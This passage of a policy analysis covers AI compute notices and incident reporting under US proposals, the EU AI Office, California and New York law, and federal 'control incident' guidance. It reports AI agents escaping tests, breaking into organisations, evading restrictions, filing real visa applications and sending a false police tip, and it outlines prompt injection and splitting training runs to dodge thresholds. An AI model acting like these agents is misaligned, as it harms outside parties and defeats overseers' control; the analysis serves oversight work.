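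Even a classifier that was right 95% of the time would not be accurate enough for automatic reports to a regulator. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large workloads in a year, ten of which are training runs covered by the law. The classifier would catch nine or ten of these but also flag about 50 of the other 990, so roughly five alerts in six would be false. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that an error rate of 5% may be too high, and they want providers to ask customers for declarations and investigate doubtful cases before reporting anyone.

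They also suggest that providers tell the government about a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect privacy better than reporting every measurement, and it would give officials a short list to investigate. But a provider can suspect a violation only if it knows what the customer was supposed to do. If developers had to notify Commerce about large runs, a provider would need to know whether its customer had done so, but BIS would have kept that information confidential. The recipient could solve this by giving the developer a receipt for each notice, which the developer could show to its provider.

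Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to make American developers report for themselves. For foreign customers of cloud providers, it used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model. The proposed rule did not require providers to check American developers, although Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to them.

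#### Evasion

A developer could evade a fixed compute threshold by splitting a training run among providers. Bank customers did something similar when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some began to split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. If a developer rented 40,000 chips for 30 days from each of three providers in turn and ran them at 35% utilisation, each provider would count 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is below a threshold of 10^26, but the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26.

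Providers could partly defend against this by tracking how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the running total. A customer using 40,000 chips at that rate would pass 10^26 in 83 days if it stayed, so a provider would have reason to ask why it was leaving after 30. To confirm their suspicions, the three providers would have to compare customers, and American competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim want the competition authorities to publish guidance on this. They also point to a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find out which customers they share without revealing the rest.

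The banking precedent also shows that a reporting duty achieves little without enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Enforcement also costs money. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million and paid for 350 staff, though a compute scheme would have far fewer companies to supervise.

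Customer checks work worst when the cloud provider and the AI developer are the same company or share financial interests. Google trains models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their cloud providers. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with such ties have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, since both gain from rapid progress. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the providers.

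| Who reports | What the recipient learns | Likely false alarms | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, as under Executive Order 14110 | Plans, security, compute and test results | Runs that the company later cancels or shrinks | Companies that stay silent or test very little |
| Cloud provider, for high-risk customers (Egan and Heim) | Identity, ownership and approximate compute | Legitimate foreign customers; heavy use for purposes other than training | Domestic developers with clear ownership; developers with their own chips |
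| Cloud provider, on reasonable suspicion (Heim and colleagues) | A few cases, with evidence | Misclassified workloads | Split runs; providers allied with the developer |

The best arrangement seems to be for every developer above the threshold to submit a notice, and for computing providers to submit records to check it against. The notice has to come from the developer because no one else can explain the run, but only an outsider can reveal that a notice is missing. The same recipient would need both the notices and the records in order to compare them.

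### Registries of models and chips

McKernon and colleagues propose a permanent national register of advanced models instead of one-time or quarterly notices about training runs. Before releasing a model, a developer would record its size, training compute, data, general design, security, test results and intended functions, then review the entry twice a year. The government would run the register itself, keep sensitive entries confidential and fine companies a percentage of their annual turnover if they failed to register.

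The proposal also makes businesses that use a model responsible for checking that it is registered. A developer that did not register its model would lose customers as well as risk a fine, so the recipient would not have to find every offender itself. But this pressure works only on models for sale, because a company that used a powerful model only internally would have no deployment to register and no customers to check.

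Existing registers mostly serve other purposes, and an official could not learn from any of the following that someone had started a training run of 10^26 operations. New York City has listed algorithms used by its own agencies since a 2019 mayoral order. China's register, announced in 2021, covers algorithms that can generate content or influence public opinion, and providers must file within ten days of publication. The EU's register holds basic details of high-risk systems.

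South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its implementing decree applies extra safety duties to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and also meet other criteria. Companies must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The ministry therefore learns what a company did about the risks, which is more useful than a compute figure alone. However, it may learn this long after training began. The ministry also promotes the country's AI industry, so companies might find it sympathetic, and outsiders might doubt that it would press hard on a national champion.

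Governments could also record the hardware. Chaudhry proposed that BIS keep a register of every cluster above the order's threshold, including the individual chips. Chip makers would report large sales and the buyers' identities, and data centres would report how many chips of each type they held. BIS could then see which companies had enough computing power to train a reportable model and question those that had sent no notice. It would also have to question many companies that use their chips for something else, and the register would go out of date whenever someone resold hardware without telling BIS.

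American legislators have concentrated on chips that leave the country. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would have Commerce require exported advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. These duties would take effect only after Congress enacted the bill and Commerce implemented it. Because the bill is aimed at smuggling, it would not cover a cluster of 100,000 chips in Texas, which Biden's order would have required its owner to report.

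BIS would be the natural recipient of this information because it issues the licences and already knows where the exporter said each chip would go. This role suits it better than its earlier job of reading test results.

American officials might also learn about large training runs through the notices that developers send to the EU AI Office. Smith and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the United States could require companies to send it whatever they report to the EU. This would add little work for companies and require no American threshold, but American officials would then depend on European legislators to decide what they are told.

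### Can the same body receive compute notices and incident reports?

Compute notices and incident reports may need different recipients. BIS designed its rule around quarterly filings, while California gives companies as little as 24 hours to report an incident. An official who compares chip purchases with training plans is unlikely to know how to contain a stolen model. Companies may also hesitate to report their failures to a body that controls their exports, even if they are willing to tell it about their data centres.

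These differences justify separate staff and deadlines more than separate agencies. A single department can have one office that reads quarterly filings and another that takes urgent calls at night. Chaudhry's one-week notice of unexpected behaviour would have gone to BIS, which would also have received the quarterly reports. That notice falls between the two kinds of disclosure. If testing shows that a model is far better at hacking than its developer expected, nobody has been harmed yet, but the recipient would need to know what hardware the model runs on and who holds its weights.

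The Medicare breach shows why an incident team would want the compute records. The register that McKernon and colleagues propose would not have listed the unreleased OpenAI model behind the breach, because developers register models at deployment. Reports like those in the BIS proposal cover models still in development. If the model was large enough to be covered, investigators could have learned from such reports what OpenAI was training at the time and how it was protecting the work. They could then have asked which of the company's other current runs had the same internet access.

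Compute notices and incident reports can still go to separate recipients if those recipients can match their records. The simplest way would be for the developer to give each model an identifier in its first compute notice and repeat it in any later incident report. McKernon and colleagues propose something similar, linking a model register to a database of incidents. The body that holds the notices would also need legal permission to share them with the incident team within hours, which confidentiality rules written for industrial surveys might not allow. Otherwise the incident team would have to ask the company which of its unreleased models was responsible, and would have no independent record to check the answer against.

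## What must be reported to the EU AI Office, and what can it do with a report?

The EU AI Office receives both compute notices and incident reports, so it can compare them without another agency's permission. Few governments collected either when the EU's rules took effect. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

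For the first year, until 2 August 2026, companies had to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, but it could not yet penalise them for failing to report. Most of the incidents that have since tested the system happened in the last three months of that period.

### What providers owe the AI Office

The two-week deadline for compute notices comes from Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, which presume that a model above the 10^25 threshold poses "systemic risk". The Commission's guidance names four such risks, which The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* lists as help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.

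Providers of these models have extra duties. They must assess and reduce the risks, have outside experts test the model, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. If a provider never sends the compute notice, the AI Office may not know to expect incident reports from that company.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models of any size to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The AI Office receives the technical documentation on request. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents and any further information it needs to check compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An official who receives an incident report may therefore have to request a description of the model before analysing what went wrong.

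Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The report must include possible corrective measures. The provider must also tell national authorities "as appropriate", which leaves the provider to judge when that is.

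The Act doesn't say how many days count as undue delay. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach because it wanted to understand the facts, and a company could give the AI Office the same reason for a delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does set deadlines, which depend on the type of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

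| What the company sends | Article | When | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the 10^25 condition | 51 and 52 | Within two weeks | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Technical documentation | 53 and 91 | When the AI Office asks | AI Office |
| Report of a serious incident with a systemic-risk model | 55 | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate |
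| Report of a serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 73 | Two, ten or fifteen days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority |

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has criticised.

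Whether the break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported depends on the wording of the definition of a serious incident. In *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), Fischer and Presta doubt that the definition covers the attack, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI did have to report this attack but might not have to report a future one.

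OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but in September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had filed no formal report on another incident, involving the online software registry RubyGems. Independent security researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. That is plausible, but if OpenAI believed nothing harmful had happened, it would not have filed a report under a broad interpretation either.

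Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports the argument that the Act's research exemption excludes testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, read the text similarly and say this gap leaves Europeans "unprotected".

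The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Another official, quoted by Punto Informatico, was more cautious, saying that the Commission will not apply the Act to testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

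A provider may have to send the compute notice while training is still under way, so the Act applies to some companies before they have a product to sell. This gives the Commission some support, but it doesn't prove that the separate duty to report incidents starts equally early, and no court has decided the question. The Commission may also be able to avoid the dispute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say officials could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

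Even the Commission's reading would leave out some serious failures. The Medicare breach affected an Australian government website, so OpenAI could argue that it had no effect on the EU market and did not have to be reported to the AI Office. But the AI Office supervises the model, and the same model might have done the same thing in Europe a week later, so the victim's location is a poor guide to how dangerous the behaviour was.

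### When one failure leads to two reports

Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft guidance, the Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover Article 55 reports to the AI Office.

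Suppose a software company sells a system that helps control an electricity network, and the system runs on a large model from another developer. The system sends a wrong instruction that destroys equipment and cuts power to a city for days. The software company has two days to report to the market surveillance authority in the country concerned. The model's developer must report to the AI Office without undue delay if its model contributed to the failure. If an attacker caused the wrong instruction, the network operator may have to file a third report under the EU's cyber-incident rules.

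The developer may not know that anything has happened. The software company has its product's logs, and its engineers may need weeks to find out whether the fault was in their code or in the model. Until they tell the developer, the AI Office depends on the national authority to inform it. This matters most if the same model causes a second failure in a different product in another country, because each national authority would have only one of the reports, and only the AI Office supervises the model.

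The division is simpler if one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, because the AI Office supervises both and could investigate them together. The Office also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

The draft guidance is also poorly suited to failures that build up gradually. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the guidance assumes one AI system and one event. The paper cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices although no company had arranged it. Each seller could truthfully report that its own system had worked properly.

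The threshold for reporting harm to people's rights is also high. According to a summary on Mondaq, the draft guidance makes an infringement of fundamental rights reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. If a hiring system wrongly rejected a few dozen applicants at one company, the incident might never be reported, even if the underlying model had the same fault everywhere it was used.

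It may be some time before many companies use the national route, because the EU has postponed most obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The AI Office is already receiving incident reports on general-purpose models.

### How reports have reached the AI Office

The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information that the Code of Practice requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template is available as PDF and Word files, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), so a company can complete it offline and keep its own record of what it disclosed. The form doesn't verify that its recipient works for the AI Office, so the company still has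 to confirm the address separately.

Companies have also spoken to officials directly. On 31 July 2026, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their summer incidents before the public knew, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true, because the AI Office can receive a confidential briefing without telling Parliament.

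| Incident in 2026 | Who brought it to light | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | The companies involved | Yes |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Anthropic | Yes, according to the Commission |
| OpenAI agents take over pages of DseWiki | Independent researchers | Yes, according to the Commission, though Euractiv reported otherwise |
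| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | Independent researchers | None by 18 September |

Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website that software developers edit together, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some tried to evade their own restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. That is about 280 changes a day, and hardly any of them would look like a serious incident by itself.

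The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent a report about the website, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Eleven days later, Euractiv said the company had not reported it. Euractiv was citing its own earlier coverage, which may have been correct before the report arrived. The Commission's spokesman declined to say when the report arrived.

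A dated receipt would have settled the matter between the company and the regulator, and the Commission could have published the date without revealing anything about the incident. A receipt would also help show whether a company had reported without undue delay. The AI Office already gives a reference number to members of the public who complain through its online tool.

That tool is one of three that the AI Office offers to individuals and businesses, and none of them is for a provider's own incident reports. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes who can use each one. One lets individuals and organisations complain about AI systems that the office supervises, but they must identify themselves, and it does not cover breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Another lets engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to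 a provider report anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. The third lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain that the model's provider has broken the rules.

The researchers who found the DseWiki and RubyGems incidents do not obviously fit any of these groups. They were outsiders whose findings concerned the providers of general-purpose models. The owner of a website that agents have taken over would have the same problem. Outsiders can still write to the Commission or go to the press. But the AI Office could easily add a form for them, and two of the four incidents in the table suggest that it should.

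Outside testing raises a similar problem. Google's Gemini broke into three companies while another laboratory was testing it, and Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public. The Act requires the model's provider to report serious incidents, so if the tester notices one first, the AI Office has to wait for the tester to tell the provider and the provider to report it.

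Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists that companies do report incidents but that the Commission still lacks an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing and that the Commission has learned of some cases from the press.

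### What the AI Office can do after a report

The AI Office's questions usually begin with an incident report. The office can send a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Officials may also question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

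The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August, less than a month after it gained these powers. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external testing and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Most recipients were answering questions about copyright and transparency, although press reports that the EU had questioned over 30 companies could suggest a broad inquiry into dangerous models.

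The AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over were insufficient, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg's sources say the Commission contacted both companies in October about the escapes and asked whether any EU organisations had been affected. On 6 November it sent further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe and which models were responsible.

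A regulator with complete reports wouldn't need to ask a company how many incidents it had suffered, so the questions suggest that the AI Office had received individual reports but still lacked a reliable count. Giving each model a fixed identifier would link incident reports to compute notices and let officials group the incidents they already know about.

Euronews described the Commission as investigating the two companies in October, but in early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. By early December, more than four months had passed since officials confirmed that the companies had briefed them.

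The Commission tells companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker than the "limited-use" protection proposed in Australia, which would keep a compulsory report out of penalty proceedings. An EU company can still be required to answer questions about what it reported. If OpenAI and Anthropic face proceedings while companies that reported nothing escape scrutiny, other developers may conclude that it is safer to read "serious incident" narrowly.

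Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, as happened at first with the EU's privacy and cybersecurity laws. He argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. For failures to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists warnings, sales restrictions, withdrawal and public disclosure among the possible measures besides fines.

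### What stays confidential

Article 78 requires authorities to keep confidential the information they obtain while applying the Act. The Commission has mostly been careful about what it reveals publicly from its files. It did not name the companies that received the first safety requests, and Regnier declined to describe what providers had handed over.

The Commission has been more open about who has reported. Its spokespeople confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the German website but none about RubyGems. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that she had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Bloomberg's sources discussed the Commission's plans for formal proceedings even though they described the information as confidential.

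A company should therefore expect the technical details of its report to stay private but the report's existence to become known. This openness is useful because public confirmation that a company has reported nothing can embarrass it long before a fine could. But it also discourages prompt reporting by companies that hope to keep an incident quiet. While the contents stay secret, outsiders cannot check whether the AI Office acted on them.

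### Is the AI Office equipped for the job?

The AI Office has the clearest legal authority of any recipient discussed so far. It is the correct recipient for a company's Article 55 report, and it can demand answers and propose penalties if the report is poor. It is less clear whether the office has the capacity to act on the reports it receives.

The office employs around 125 people, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Only 36 of its staff worked in the unit that evaluates advanced models when its powers took effect, The Next Web reports. If they divided the four systemic risks evenly, nine people would cover each risk across all the world's major developers. The Commission has announced another 38 staff to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026), but it is unclear whether the 125 includes them.

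Five members of the European Parliament from different parties warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Benifei, one of the five, later called for more technical staff, operational independence and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also thinks the office needs far more people and expertise.

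A panel of independent scientists partly makes up for the shortage. The panel, which includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, met on 9 October. Its members can help officials decide what to ask a developer after an escape. They are unlikely to be on call to read reports at night, so the office's own staff still have to assess urgent reports first.

The AI Office and its external evaluators also struggled for months to gain access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which the United States had placed under export control orders. An EU official, speaking anonymously, said this could happen again. Since August, the Office has had the power to request access, which may help with a reluctant company but cannot lift an American export restriction. The Commission has promised a plan for structured access.

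Critics also doubt that the EU is willing to act. The same official conceded that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase the tension. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts questioned how far the office's powers extend as more models escaped from tests.

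Regnier says the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already forced companies to give regulators information. Providers have answered the requests the Commission has sent since August, which supports his claim about information. The requests are weaker evidence that the rules are fit for purpose, because outside researchers revealed two of the incidents and the Commission could only ask about problems that someone had already noticed.

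Member states could fill some of the gaps. A national authority can contact the owner of a hacked website in the local language, and it receives reports on high-risk systems that the AI Office would want to compare with its own. The AI Office and national authorities would need to exchange reports quickly. The AI Office can forward a public complaint to a national authority, but Article 55 lets the provider decide when to tell national authorities about an incident. The article does not list the organisation whose systems were attacked as a recipient, although, as in the Medicare case, only that organisation's staff may be able to fix the vulnerability.

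## Which bodies in the United States receive AI incident reports?

The United States has no counterpart to the EU AI Office. Binding duties to report come from the states, where a developer whose model causes harm may have to report to a state agency. No federal AI law requires a report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had not settled what counts as an incident, how companies should report one or which bodies should investigate. Federal officials have relied on voluntary guidance and public demands, and since October 2026 the White House has insisted that developers tell it about incidents.

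### The state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", usually one that involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk | A "critical safety incident", with a similar definition |
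| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's definition of an incident covers four kinds of event. Three require harm: an intrusion into a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test that the developer designed to provoke it.

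In California, a company must send the 24-hour notice to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency. This does not have to be the Office of Emergency Services. A company that has not listed possible recipients in advance must identify the right one within those 24 hours.

In California, AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires, earthquakes and cyberattacks, so it is used to passing on urgent warnings but new to judging AI models. In New York, they go to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to notify it of cyberattacks within 72 hours. The department has experience pursuing companies that report late, but it will need new staff who understand AI models.

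SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services can still pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The office must publish a yearly summary without company names, starting on 1 January 2027, so the public has no official count yet.

California's first summary may show very few reports. If so, the state's narrow definition will be a likelier explanation than a lack of incidents. Axios noted that the state laws did not capture the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the year. Nobody died or was injured in that attack or in the Medicare breach. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised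 behaviour by AI agents between July and October 2026. About half of these reached someone outside the company. The co-founder's own tally, which is harder to check, is above 80.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Reporting to one state does not satisfy another state's requirement, so a developer operating nationwide has to check each state's definition and deadline.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the White House's demand

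The federal government became more insistent after Anthropic disclosed some minor but embarrassing incidents in early October. In July the company had begun searching its test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models might have reached real systems. It started with cybersecurity tests and later widened the search to less serious cases.

In one of these, a Claude model was assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 applications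 to August 2025, but other accounts place them in 2026.

In a test on 18 July, another Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted an invented claim that someone matching a description had been near the scene. The website's spam filter caught the message before any detective read it. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content for its task and did not appear to be trying to mislead anyone.

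Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. It informed the State Department about the visa applications the next day. The police criticised the delay. As in the Medicare breach, most of the delay came before the company discovered the incident. Anthropic then took nine days to notify the police, compared with OpenAI's 29. Nine days is within California's ordinary limit but longer than New York's three-day limit, although neither law would have covered the tip, because it injured nobody.

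The State Department heard about the May application at least 130 days after receiving it. According to the TechRadar commentary, organisations typically keep such logs for only 90 days. A victim notified late may therefore have no records of its own left to check the notice against.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump set up on 4 October, responded on Friday 9 October. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence. The force said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm, adding, "This notification and remediation process is not optional". According to *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, the Polish broadcaster TVN24's account of Axios' reporting, the force also wanted Anthropic to be fully open with the public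 and the affected organisations and to make amends to them. It expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement and would not tolerate late reports. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the visa applications prompted this first "action" by the task force.

The force named no penalty for companies that did not comply and no way of checking whether they had, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* also notes. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. This suggests that no established reporting channel existed on 9 October.

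A company that ignores a statement by a White House task force probably risks political trouble more than a fine, because the statement is not a statute or a regulation. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the task force, implied this on 17 October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he described mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering. He also rejected the idea that a developer can blame an autonomous system for what happened: "If your product does that, you are responsible".

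Clayton's argument about responsibility may matter more to a company's lawyers than the demand for notification, because federal prosecutors and regulators can use existing laws against a company without any new reporting duty. The force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which end on 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October.

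Until then, a company has to decide for itself whom to contact. Anthropic dealt directly with the State Department and the Philadelphia police, and told the task force that the activity had stopped. This worked because Anthropic knew whose websites its models had used. A company that finds only an unfamiliar internet address in its logs may not know which agency to contact first.

### What is a "control incident"?

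On 16 October three federal agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, gave developers more precise guidance. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. NIST wrote its part through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models. The NSA contributed through its Super Intelligence Security Center.

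The three agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the limits of the task or keep humans in control. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

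In a cybersecurity incident, the computer system or the information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that endanger the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information, along with violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use rules. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making unauthorised payments or moving machinery.

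The table applies these definitions to five cases. The agencies have not ruled on any of them, so the classifications are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's server without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent submits real visa applications instead of practice ones | Yes | Arguable |
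| An agent leaks a password after obeying an attacker's instruction on a web page | No, because the attacker directed it | Yes |
| An intruder copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| Staff find and close an internet connection in a test environment before any agent uses it | Near-miss | Probably not |

The distinction affects which agency should receive a report. CISA takes reports about compromised computers and can help their owners. CAISSI and the NSA's centre are interested in why an agent did something nobody had asked it to do. CISA would have had little to repair after the visa applications, but CAISSI could have asked why the model responded to a broken practice page by using a real one.

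The visa case could count as a cybersecurity incident, even though Hoefer considers it a control incident and not a conventional intrusion, and the State Department said its systems were intact. Submitting false applications may well have broken the website's acceptable use rules, which would bring the case under the wider part of NIST's definition. A company that relied only on the contrast between source and target could therefore leave CISA off its list.

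The word "uninstructed" is also hard to apply in practice, because a web page can carry a hidden command that an agent reads and obeys, an attack known as prompt injection. If an agent breaks into a server after reading hundreds of web pages, its developer may need days to rule out such a command. The company will have to notify someone before it knows which definition fits. It can tell both CISA and CAISSI at once and say that it does not yet know the cause.

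The threshold of "significant" actions is also vague. The agencies tell each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores in advance, and they list a common scale as future work. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether to report the same false police tip. The near-miss category makes that disagreement matter less if companies also report near-misses.

### Practice 9 and the two federal routes

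The last stage of the guidance, "Report", has three practices: coordinating with affected parties (practice 8), notifying government (practice 9), and sharing information publicly (practice 10). Under practice 9, according to Frances Green's summary in the National Law Review, a company first meets its legal reporting obligations, including reports of cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. It then voluntarily sends information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the same sequence.

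These voluntary reports to CAISI should cover what a normal breach report does, such as how the intruder entered and which files were exposed. But they should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, including what task it had, which limits it crossed and what its reasoning looked like beforehand.

Other practices supply the evidence for such a report. The developer preserves the model's weights and test environment as far as the investigation requires, along with time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. People check the key facts, as do models from a different family than the one that caused the incident, because a related model might share its faults or conceal them. The developer also looks for similar behaviour in its other agents. The email about the Medicare breach offered to provide supporting evidence only in a later briefing, but a company that followed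 these practices could send much of it with its first notice.

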